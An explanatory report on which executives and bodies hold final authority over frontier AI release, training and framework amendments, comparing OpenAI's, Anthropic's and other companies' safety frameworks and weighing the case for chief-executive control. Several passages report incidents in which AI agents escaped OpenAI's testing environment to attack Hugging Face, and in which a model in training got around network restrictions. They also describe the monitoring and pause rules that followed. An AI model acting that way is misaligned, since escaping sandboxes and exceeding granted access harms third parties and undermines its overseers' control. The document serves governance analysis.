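# Chief executives as final decision-makers on frontier AI safety

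## Frontier safety decisions and the companies that make them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build such models, and most of them have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. Several of these frameworks give the chief executive the final decision on whether to release a model or develop it further. These decisions can carry a risk of severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Most of the people who would suffer such harm have no part in these decisions.

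### One release, from test results to launch

To see how a release decision is made under OpenAI's procedure, suppose the company has just trained a model that is unusually good at programming, and the product team wants to launch it next month.

Staff begin with automated tests, some of which measure how well the model finds and exploits flaws in software. They use a variant of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. For each test the company has fixed in advance a score that points to danger, and this model scores above it. The staff put the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders that reviews evidence and recommends, but does not decide. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for more evidence, such as attempts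 by human experts to misuse the model. Here it concludes that the model has reached "High" capability in cybersecurity, which means roughly that the model removes bottlenecks that now limit large-scale cyberattacks. (The level above is "Critical", for capabilities that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.)

OpenAI can launch a model rated High only once it has adequate safeguards, so the staff write a second report. It lists how the model could cause severe harm and the protection against each harm, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask of it, and checking the identity of customers who want its full abilities. It also gives evidence that these protections work and assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Suppose the SAG reads this report, is not persuaded, and recommends launching only to vetted customers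 until the monitoring improves.

The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a designee, who decides whether to release the model, use it internally or continue training it. The chief executive may follow the SAG's advice, reject it, or decide without waiting for it. If the decision is to go ahead, OpenAI launches the model and publishes a summary of the tests and its reasoning. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

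These decisions rest mostly on judgment. Test scores inform the SAG's view of whether a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI leaves the finding to a judgment on all the evidence, and its standard for safeguards, that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is not numerical. OpenAI could not have borrowed a number from elsewhere either. The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, says in a footnote that there is no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk. Who signs off therefore matters, because two competent people could read the same two reports and reach opposite answers.

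### Where safety frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a 27-page document that sorted risks by category and level. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, told Axios, "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and to put mitigations in place. Only three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed policies by then, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

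The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks, from companies ranging from the best-known American laboratories to Naver, a South Korean internet company, and G42 of Abu Dhabi. In most of them, the company names a few capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, usually help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. It then describes the level at which each capability becomes dangerous and promises stronger protections once a model reaches that level.

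The frameworks differ more on what happens if the protections are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve, and conditions for halting development in eight. xAI's framework, for instance, had conditions for halting deployment but not development. All twelve addressed accountability, but METR counts an intention to set up oversight as accountability, which is much weaker than a rule that binds the person in charge.

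These documents began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union has a code of practice with similar expectations for the companies that sign it. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet both sets of rules, though it continues to treat the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The company still writes its own thresholds and procedures, including the procedure for choosing who decides.

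### Five decisions

A framework may leave release and other decisions to a chief executive. Five of these decisions are worth separating, because a check that works well on one may have no effect on another.

Release is the decision the public sees, and companies often limit or delay a release rather than simply approving or refusing it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, with a Critical rating, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra altogether for a time. As company statements often do, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "we" to describe that choice, which leaves open whether the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, made it himself.

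**Internal use** starts when employees put a model to practical work. No customer can misuse the model at this stage, but it may have wide permissions. OpenAI employees can give an internal model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The main worry is misalignment, meaning that the model acts on aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI therefore asks for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity.

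**Continued training** matters because a model can do damage before anyone has decided to use it. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, with which the state sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But by OpenAI's own account, monitoring was not running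 on the model that escaped. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for about two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In September, a model in training got around its network restrictions, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI adopts that rule for itself, continuing training will require a documented go/no-go decision, much as release does now.

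**Acceptance of residual risk** is easy to overlook because it is part of the other decisions. No safeguard is perfect, so someone has to accept the remaining danger on behalf of the people outside the company who will live with it. OpenAI assigns this task to the chief executive and lists it separately from the SAG's task of assessing how large the remaining risk is. Neither expertise in assessing a risk nor the position of chief executive gives someone special standing to accept it on behalf of strangers.

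The last decision is **amendment** of the framework, which in some ways matters more than the others. Companies rewrite these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. There are good reasons to revise. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 version did not yet specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before reaching that point. By August 2026 it thought its Astra model might have reached it, and announced a rewrite. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating in cybersecurity on 1 September. But OpenAI handles proposed amendments the same way as launches. The SAG makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides, so the person whom the rules constrain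 can also change them, subject to any action by the board.

### What each office in a company can do

State law determines who can do what inside an American company. OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are both Delaware corporations, so this section describes Delaware law, which other states largely share.

The board of directors is in charge of the company, but it meets a limited number of times a year and delegates the running of the business to officers, led by the chief executive. A chief executive who launches a model is therefore using authority delegated by the board, which can forbid the launch or dismiss the chief executive. The board has to act as a body, normally by majority vote, so a single director who objects cannot stop a launch alone. Directors also depend on management for much of what they know about a model, and management may want to launch it.

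A board can have a say in model launches through an approval right, which requires its consent before a decision takes effect, or a reversal right, which lets it undo a decision that management has already made. If the directors are slow, badly informed or divided, the model stays in the laboratory under an approval right but is released under a reversal right. In the chapters that follow, a chief executive has final authority when he or she can make a go/no-go decision without anyone else's consent. A chief executive can therefore have final authority while the board holds a reversal right, but not while it holds an approval right.

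A board committee is a group of directors with the powers that the board gives it, which are set out in the committee's charter. These may include the power to delay a launch, or may amount to little more than a right to ask questions. Bodies like the SAG have similar names, but their members work for the company, and at OpenAI the chief executive or a designee appoints them.

Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger. They do not run the company, and even a shareholder with a majority of the votes cannot order a model's release in that capacity alone. However, a controlling shareholder can replace the directors, and the directors know this when they make decisions. The controlling shareholder may be a founder with special voting shares, a parent company or a non-profit. When the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, the board's power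 to dismiss the chief executive is much weaker.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. In Delaware, directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors who reject a profitable launch on safety grounds can cite the company's stated purpose if shareholders complain, but the form does not oblige them to reject it. Members of the public cannot sue over how directors balance these interests, since Delaware reserves that claim for shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the stock (or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less). The form does not change the chief executive's authority, so a public benefit corporation can give its chief executive the final decision on every model or on none.

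### The five companies

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. California has sued both. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also in San Francisco. It makes the Claude models, and its chief executive is Dario Amodei. It too is a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects directors to Anthropic's board.

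Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis leads from London, develops the Gemini models. It is part of Google and has no outside shareholders, so the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, ultimately oversees it.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, develops AI models largely for its own products. Mark Zuckerberg is its chief executive, chairs its board and holds a majority of shareholder votes.

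Elon Musk founded xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in 2023, and merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026.

At all five companies, someone has to make the final decision about a dangerous model. Who that should be, and what should be able to overturn the decision, may well depend on how easily the decision can be undone. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) it has published. It also matters how quickly the decision can be made. OpenAI has built a control system that stops further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reported. A board would take longer, because it has to hear that something is wrong, convene and vote. During the attack on Hugging Face, according to the state, even OpenAI's staff did not know for days that there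 was anything to stop.

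## Who has the final decision under each company's framework

OpenAI leaves the final decision to its chief executive. Anthropic leaves it to its chief executive and one other member of staff, and the other large developers mostly leave it to unnamed executives or committees. Several companies also promise "oversight" or "review" by someone else, which can mean anything from the power to veto a decision to only being informed of it. Comparing the frameworks therefore requires distinguishing six powers that a person or body can have over a go/no-go decision.

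### Six powers

An adviser can recommend a course of action, but the recipient can reject it. A decider makes the decision, and has final authority if nobody else has to consent. Co-deciders must all agree to a launch, so any one of them can block it.

The holder of an approval right can also block a launch, but usually has less say in the details, because others write the proposal and the approver accepts or refuses it. The holder of a reversal right can undo a decision only after management has made it. Some bodies have only a right to be notified. Notification alone doesn't change a decision, but a board must know about a launch to be able to reverse it.

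Where a framework's wording is vague, one useful test is whether a launch can go ahead without a response from the person or body in question. A launch has to wait for a co-decider or an approver, but not for an adviser or a board with the right to reverse the decision. A committee that "oversees" launches but cannot hold one up therefore has at most a right of reversal.

### OpenAI's chief executive and the Safety Advisory Group

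Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, 15 April 2025) assigns these powers to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". That person's decisions are final because they don't require anyone else's consent.

OpenAI's framework sets no conditions on who the designee may be, so the chief executive could hand a launch decision to the executive responsible for that product. OpenAI does not promise to publish the designee's name.

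Members of the SAG come from different parts of the company. The chief executive or designee appoints them for one year at a time and may reappoint them. The chair, whom leadership also chooses, makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. OpenAI reasonably explains the short terms as a way to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping people who know the work. But short terms also let leadership drop a member who objects too often by not reappointing them.

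At OpenAI, the SAG can only recommend, and leadership can decide without its participation. This rule prevents SAG members from delaying a launch by withholding their advice, and OpenAI adds that the SAG cannot "filibuster". OpenAI did not limit the rule to emergencies or to decisions that reduce risk. There is a good case for it in an emergency, when a company may have to restrict a model before a committee can meet, but OpenAI already has a separate fast-track procedure for urgent reports.

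The SAG does decide some narrower questions. It determines whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, which matters because a model outside the framework's scope gets no SAG review. It also approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it can require deeper testing. Its safeguard recommendations, however, are supposed to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk.

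If the chief executive went ahead with a launch against the SAG's advice, OpenAI's employees could find out, but the public might not. OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. The summary that OpenAI publishes need not include the SAG's advice, so an outsider who reads the launch documents may well be unable to tell whether the SAG supported or opposed the launch.

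The board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand information from leadership. Appendix B does not require a launch to wait while the directors decide. In September 2024 OpenAI announced a stronger power for the SSC, to delay a release until its concerns were addressed, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*, but the framework does not include that power.

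It is also not entirely clear which board the framework refers to. Version 2, which OpenAI wrote before its restructuring, mentions a single board of directors, but the Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC now each have one. The Foundation's board is more likely, because the SSC belongs to it and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, governs safety practices across all of OpenAI.

### The promised rewrite

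OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because, as Constantin reported, it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by mid-November. It rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework on 1 September. In mid-November Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, still described the framework as a combination of scalable automated evaluations and deeper assessments with experts, the two kinds of test in version 2. A journalist's description is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have changed its internal rules without publishing them. On balance, Appendix B is still the best guide to who decides.

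OpenAI has also added requirements by announcement. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring samples every token (the small units of text a model produces) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. This is a serious commitment, but OpenAI can make or withdraw such a rule without changing its published framework, and it is unclear from the announcement who inside the company would have to agree to either step.

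OpenAI described its process again on 18 November 2026. Models now pass through three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and need a safety review to move from one to the next. The new process reaches further back into training than version 2, under which the SAG's duties apply mainly to deployments. But OpenAI also wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under version 2, the SAG is responsible for reviewing every deployment in scope, whereas "may", read literally, makes that review optional. Perhaps OpenAI only worded its blog post loosely, but the literal reading is plausible because leadership could already act without the SAG. In that sentence, OpenAI also doesn't specify who makes the determinations.

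In July 2026, OpenAI reorganised the safety teams that supply evidence for these decisions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team that month, but OpenAI says the team still exists. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported in *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* that Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety work, was leaving and that Saachi Jain was his interim replacement. The safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, and OpenAI has kept the post of head of preparedness.

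None of this changes who has the final decision. Version 2 does not mention a Preparedness team or specify who writes the two reports the SAG relies on, but the quality of the decision depends on those reports. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, defended the merger by arguing that safety engineers would have a say earlier in model development and launch decisions, and early influence can be more useful than a late objection. The drawback is that the people who test a model now work under an executive who is also responsible for research.

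### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) "make the ultimate determination" about whether the company's assessment of its risks is adequate and what it will deploy or develop as a result. The RSO is a member of staff in charge of implementing the policy. Because the two decide jointly, the RSO can stop a plan by refusing to agree to it, which the SAG cannot do.

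Anthropic's policy leaves open two points that affect how much the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can constrain the chief executive. It has no procedure for a disagreement between them, though a plan they disagreed on would presumably not go ahead. It also has no rule on who appoints or removes the RSO. Since the RSO is an employee, a determined chief executive could probably replace one who refused, unless the board intervened. Even so, replacing an officer takes longer than overruling an advisory group, and more people would notice.

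The RSO's other duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, checking major contracts against the policy and making judgment calls on what the policy means. These judgment calls give the RSO considerable power because the thresholds are becoming harder to apply. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

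The chief executive and the RSO together approve a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic's experts draft it, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the RSO receive both the draft and the criticism. The report has to explain whether corresponding benefits justify the risks. OpenAI considers the narrower question of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An executive who can weigh benefits against risks has more room to approve a risky model, though the reasoning must go into the report.

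Because the Risk Report is periodic, most launches fall between two reports. Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis for a public model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the joint approval procedure applies to Risk Reports. Between reports, approval rests on the RSO's general duty to approve relevant deployment decisions. If Anthropic starts using a significant new model internally between reports, it must discuss in the next one how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

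After Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, they promptly notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision and send them the report and the internal criticism. The policy gives the board no express right to reverse the decision, so directors who disagreed would have to rely on their ordinary authority over management.

When a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, however, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. A marginal risk argument is the claim that releasing a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. Requiring more consent here makes sense because a company that makes this argument may be conceding that the total danger is high, and because the argument can justify more risk when rivals are more reckless.

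But Anthropic does not assign anyone to determine whether the argument has played a "major role". In practice, the chief executive and the RSO would be describing their own reasoning, and they could avoid the extra approval by basing their case on other grounds. Anthropic handled a similar problem better in its rule on redactions, which lets any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT classify a report as significantly redacted. For the most capable models, that classification makes an external review compulsory.

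Evading the rule would carry some risk of exposure. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and could point out that the case depends on what rivals are doing. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the LTBT the power to request an external review and required its approval of the reviewers.

Anthropic has also made promises that limit what its decision-makers may conclude. It will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Anthropic has not specified who judges whether the evidence is clear or the lead significant, apart from giving the RSO a general power to interpret the policy.

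Anthropic requires more consent than OpenAI for changes to the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. However, when Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it chose not to have the board approve its tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical.

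### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The other large developers are less specific. The clauses below come from their 2025 frameworks, and later editions may assign the decision differently.

Of the five companies, Microsoft was the clearest about who decides. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff submit their test results and a recommendation, and the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment. The framework identifies these officers only by role, and they need not include the chief executive.

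Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework of the same month left the go/no-go decision to "senior leadership". If tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold, the report goes to the senior vice president for the team that built the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The recipients therefore include the executive with the most obvious interest in launching the model.

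The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company has since revised, relied on committees. A model that had reached a critical capability level could go into general release only after an appropriate corporate governance body had found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google DeepMind named three councils, two of its own and one of Google's, as examples of bodies that might review its plans, but the framework leaves some doubt about which council would have to approve a given release.

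Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, senior decision-makers reviewed the findings of internal and external researchers, but the framework did not identify those decision-makers. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks, but it did not name anyone who decides on a release.

All five frameworks address accountability in METR's loose sense, but Meta's and xAI's do not make clear who must approve a launch. This vagueness leaves the chief executive's power intact, because management makes any decision that no rule assigns to someone else. Even a committee with an approval right offers limited protection if its members are employees whom the chief executive can overrule or replace.

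The table compares the seven frameworks. Its last column lists a right to reverse the decision only if the framework states it, although any of these companies' boards could also overrule management under ordinary company law.

| Company | Version | Date | Decider | Advisers | Who can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | April 2025 | Chief executive or designee | SAG | Board |
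| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | July 2026 | Chief executive and RSO jointly; board and LTBT must also approve if a marginal risk argument plays a major role | Internal experts and reviewers | Nobody named |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | February 2025 | "Appropriate" governance body | Internal and external experts | Nobody named |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Unnamed senior decision-makers | Internal and external researchers | Nobody named |
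| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Staff who submit a recommendation | Nobody named |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Senior leadership | Evaluation staff | Nobody named |

### One model under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

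In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model that can help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests and added filters, but expert testers still get a dangerous answer in a few of every hundred attempts. A rival has already released a comparable model with weaker filters. The chief executive wants a general release, while the safety reviewers (the Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI or the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic) want to restrict the model to vetted users until the filters improve.

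Under OpenAI's framework, the model counts as High in biology. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends the restricted release, but the chief executive launches the model to everyone. OpenAI has promised not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risk, so the chief executive must at least judge the safeguards sufficient. That judgment prevails over the SAG's unless the board steps in.

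At Anthropic, the same disagreement should stop the general release. The chief executive can try to persuade the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), accept a release limited to vetted users, or look for a new RSO. Each option takes time, and the model stays restricted in the meantime.

If the reviewers agree with the chief executive, and the case for release rests on the quality of the filters, both companies launch. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, and Anthropic's board can use its general authority over management once it learns of the decision. The outcome is the same at both companies, so a second decision-maker matters only if that person is sometimes willing to refuse.

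A rival's model could also be the main reason for release. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response, but only after rigorously confirming that the rival has released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must also conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. These are real constraints, and outsiders can partly check the last two. But the chief executive still decides whether OpenAI has met them, and does not need the board's consent. Rivals' models can also affect the decision less formally, since the SAG considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards.

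At Anthropic, both the board and the LTBT must approve the Risk Report in a case of this kind, so the trustees can block it even if the chief executive, the RSO and every director support it. This is the largest difference between the two sets of rules.

Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) approve its Risk Reports, but a model may be ready to launch between reports, when the next one is months away. Anthropic could hold the model back until then or bring the report forward, but it has not committed in its policy to doing either. If it launched first, the directors and trustees would be voting on a model that customers were already using, and their right to approve would work much like a right to reverse the launch.

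## The reasons for leaving the decision with the chief executive

Developers have published very little about why the chief executive should make the final decision. OpenAI (2023) came closest in its first Preparedness Framework, which listed three aims for its internal governance: a dedicated team, an advisory group with enough expertise, and "a final decision-maker". It assigned that last role to the chief executive or a designee without explaining why. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) explained why it had an advisory group, but not why that group should advise rather than decide. Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite at length but did not discuss the chief executive's role.

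Anyone who wants the fuller case has to piece it together from these fragments and from general arguments for executive authority. At its strongest, it has four premises:

1. Accountability: one named person who answers for the outcome takes more care than a committee whose members share the responsibility.
2. Speed: incidents and launches need decisions within hours, and part-time directors cannot give them.
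3. Judgment: a release trades possible harm against benefit, security, cost and the conduct of rivals, and only the chief executive sees all of these.
4. Legitimacy: boards hire chief executives to make such decisions and can dismiss those who make them badly.

Therefore, the chief executive should make the final decision, and nobody else's consent should be necessary.

The second half of that conclusion is harder to support than the first. All four premises could be true of a company where the chief executive decides but a second person must agree, as at Anthropic. To rule out that arrangement, a defender has to show that requiring a second person's agreement would blur accountability, take too much time or add nothing to the judgment, or that the second person would lack a proper mandate. The first premise also applies to any named person, including a head of safety, and the third is the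 main one that singles out the chief executive.

### Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame

The first premise depends on a word that people often use interchangeably with three others.

Responsibility means having a task or having contributed to an outcome. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some other training and testing runs unmonitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The people who chose where to monitor, the people who built the test environment and the chief executive, who has to provide the resources for the safety framework, could all bear some responsibility for the gap. Each could also blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

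Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as an obligation to explain one's conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, with possible consequences. Accountability doesn't require fault. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in April 1982, days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and an official inquiry later declined to blame the government for the invasion.

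Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty, and it can fall on someone other than the decision-maker. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's Senate Bill 53, and an Irish subsidiary responsible for the European code. If a launch that the chief executive approved broke the Californian law, the natural target for a fine would be the company. (What courts can impose on executives personally is a separate matter.)

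To blame someone is to judge that they acted badly. IT之家 reported that in September a model in training reached the internet through a flaw in OpenAI's configuration of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. If a single engineer had made that mistake, the engineer would have helped to cause the escape, but would deserve blame only if a careful colleague would have expected a model to search for the flaw, which might not have been the case before July.

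Under Appendix B of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive is "responsible for" making all final decisions. This assigns a task, but the first premise also requires a forum that will ask about the decision and can act on the answer.

### Does one person take more care than a committee?

There is good experimental evidence that people make less effort when a group hides their individual contributions. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins (1979) asked students to shout as loudly as they could. Students made about a quarter less noise when they believed five others were shouting with them than when they believed they were alone. Reviewing a safety report is a very different task, but a committee member who assumes that a colleague has checked the appendix is reducing their effort in a similar way. A chief executive who decides alone can't assume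 that anyone else will catch an error.

However, the same psychologists found in 1981 that the effect disappeared when participants believed that the experimenters could measure each person's noise within the group. A company could make decision-makers similarly identifiable by recording how each committee member voted, and why, or by requiring two people to sign. Either arrangement might recover much of the care that, according to the first premise, a single decision-maker takes.

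Accountability does not always improve a decision, even if it makes the chief executive take more care. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that people think more self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached the decision rather than about a particular outcome. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift their views towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to focus on defending what they did.

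This description fits a chief executive only in part. Investors' views on a profitable launch are easy to guess, and the financial conflicts are serious enough to need separate treatment. The premise also concerns accountability for the outcome, which is less useful than accountability for how the decision was made. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992), students who expected others to judge how they had decided were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing product.

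Outcomes are an especially poor guide to a chief executive's judgment when the danger is a rare catastrophe. A chief executive who takes a 1% chance of disaster will look vindicated 99 times out of 100, so a board that judges by results will learn almost nothing about whether the risk was worth taking. If the disaster does happen, dismissal is a trivial penalty compared with the harm.

A defender can reply that developers may hold the chief executive to account for the reasoning instead. OpenAI already promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is sensible, and the listed conditions give a later reader something to check. But OpenAI has not said that the justification must be written before the decision. Going by Lerner and Tetlock's findings, a chief executive who writes the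 reasons afterwards is likely to write a defence of the decision. The safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September would be better in this respect, because they would have to be written first.

The forum also needs information, and OpenAI's written rules on this have become weaker. In 2023, OpenAI promised the board appropriate documents "without needing to proactively ask", a monthly report from the Preparedness team, and sight of each case that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sent to leadership, at the time it was sent. The 2025 version omits these promises and gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports. If directors have to ask for information, they must first suspect that there is something to ask about. Anthropic moved in the other direction in April 2026 by committing to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly. It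 also has a channel through which staff can report breaches of its policy.

Outsiders might supply some of what a board lacks. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) whose staff will assess its safety work from inside. The assessors may receive source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that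 assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Even with full access, these assessors could only publish their findings. The directors and, increasingly, the state can impose consequences. ITPro reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI disputes the state's case. If the courts uphold it, it will provide much stronger accountability than anything in the framework, though only after the incidents.

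The first premise is right that an identifiable person should answer for each decision. But that is not a reason to have only one such person, and the premise fails when the board is too poorly informed or too weak to hold the chief executive accountable.

### Which decisions need an answer within hours?

Delay during an incident can cause serious harm. A board that waited for its next scheduled meeting would have met only after the attack on Hugging Face was over. Even on an emergency call, someone would have to explain to the directors what an agent had done and which servers were affected, while an executive who already knew the systems could act at once.

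Yet OpenAI has given some of its fastest decisions to people well below the chief executive. Under the monitoring rules it announced in August 2026, an apparent breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It does not mention executive sign-off. This is a good rule, partly because it settles in advance what happens when nobody is sure. It also shows that the need for speed is a reason to give authority to whoever is on duty, since the chief executive may be unreachable.

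Going ahead is usually much slower. Straight after the July attack, OpenAI paused a broad class of research work, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It took more than three weeks to confirm its suspicion that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any security incident. A company that can spend weeks on such questions usually has time to put them to its directors.

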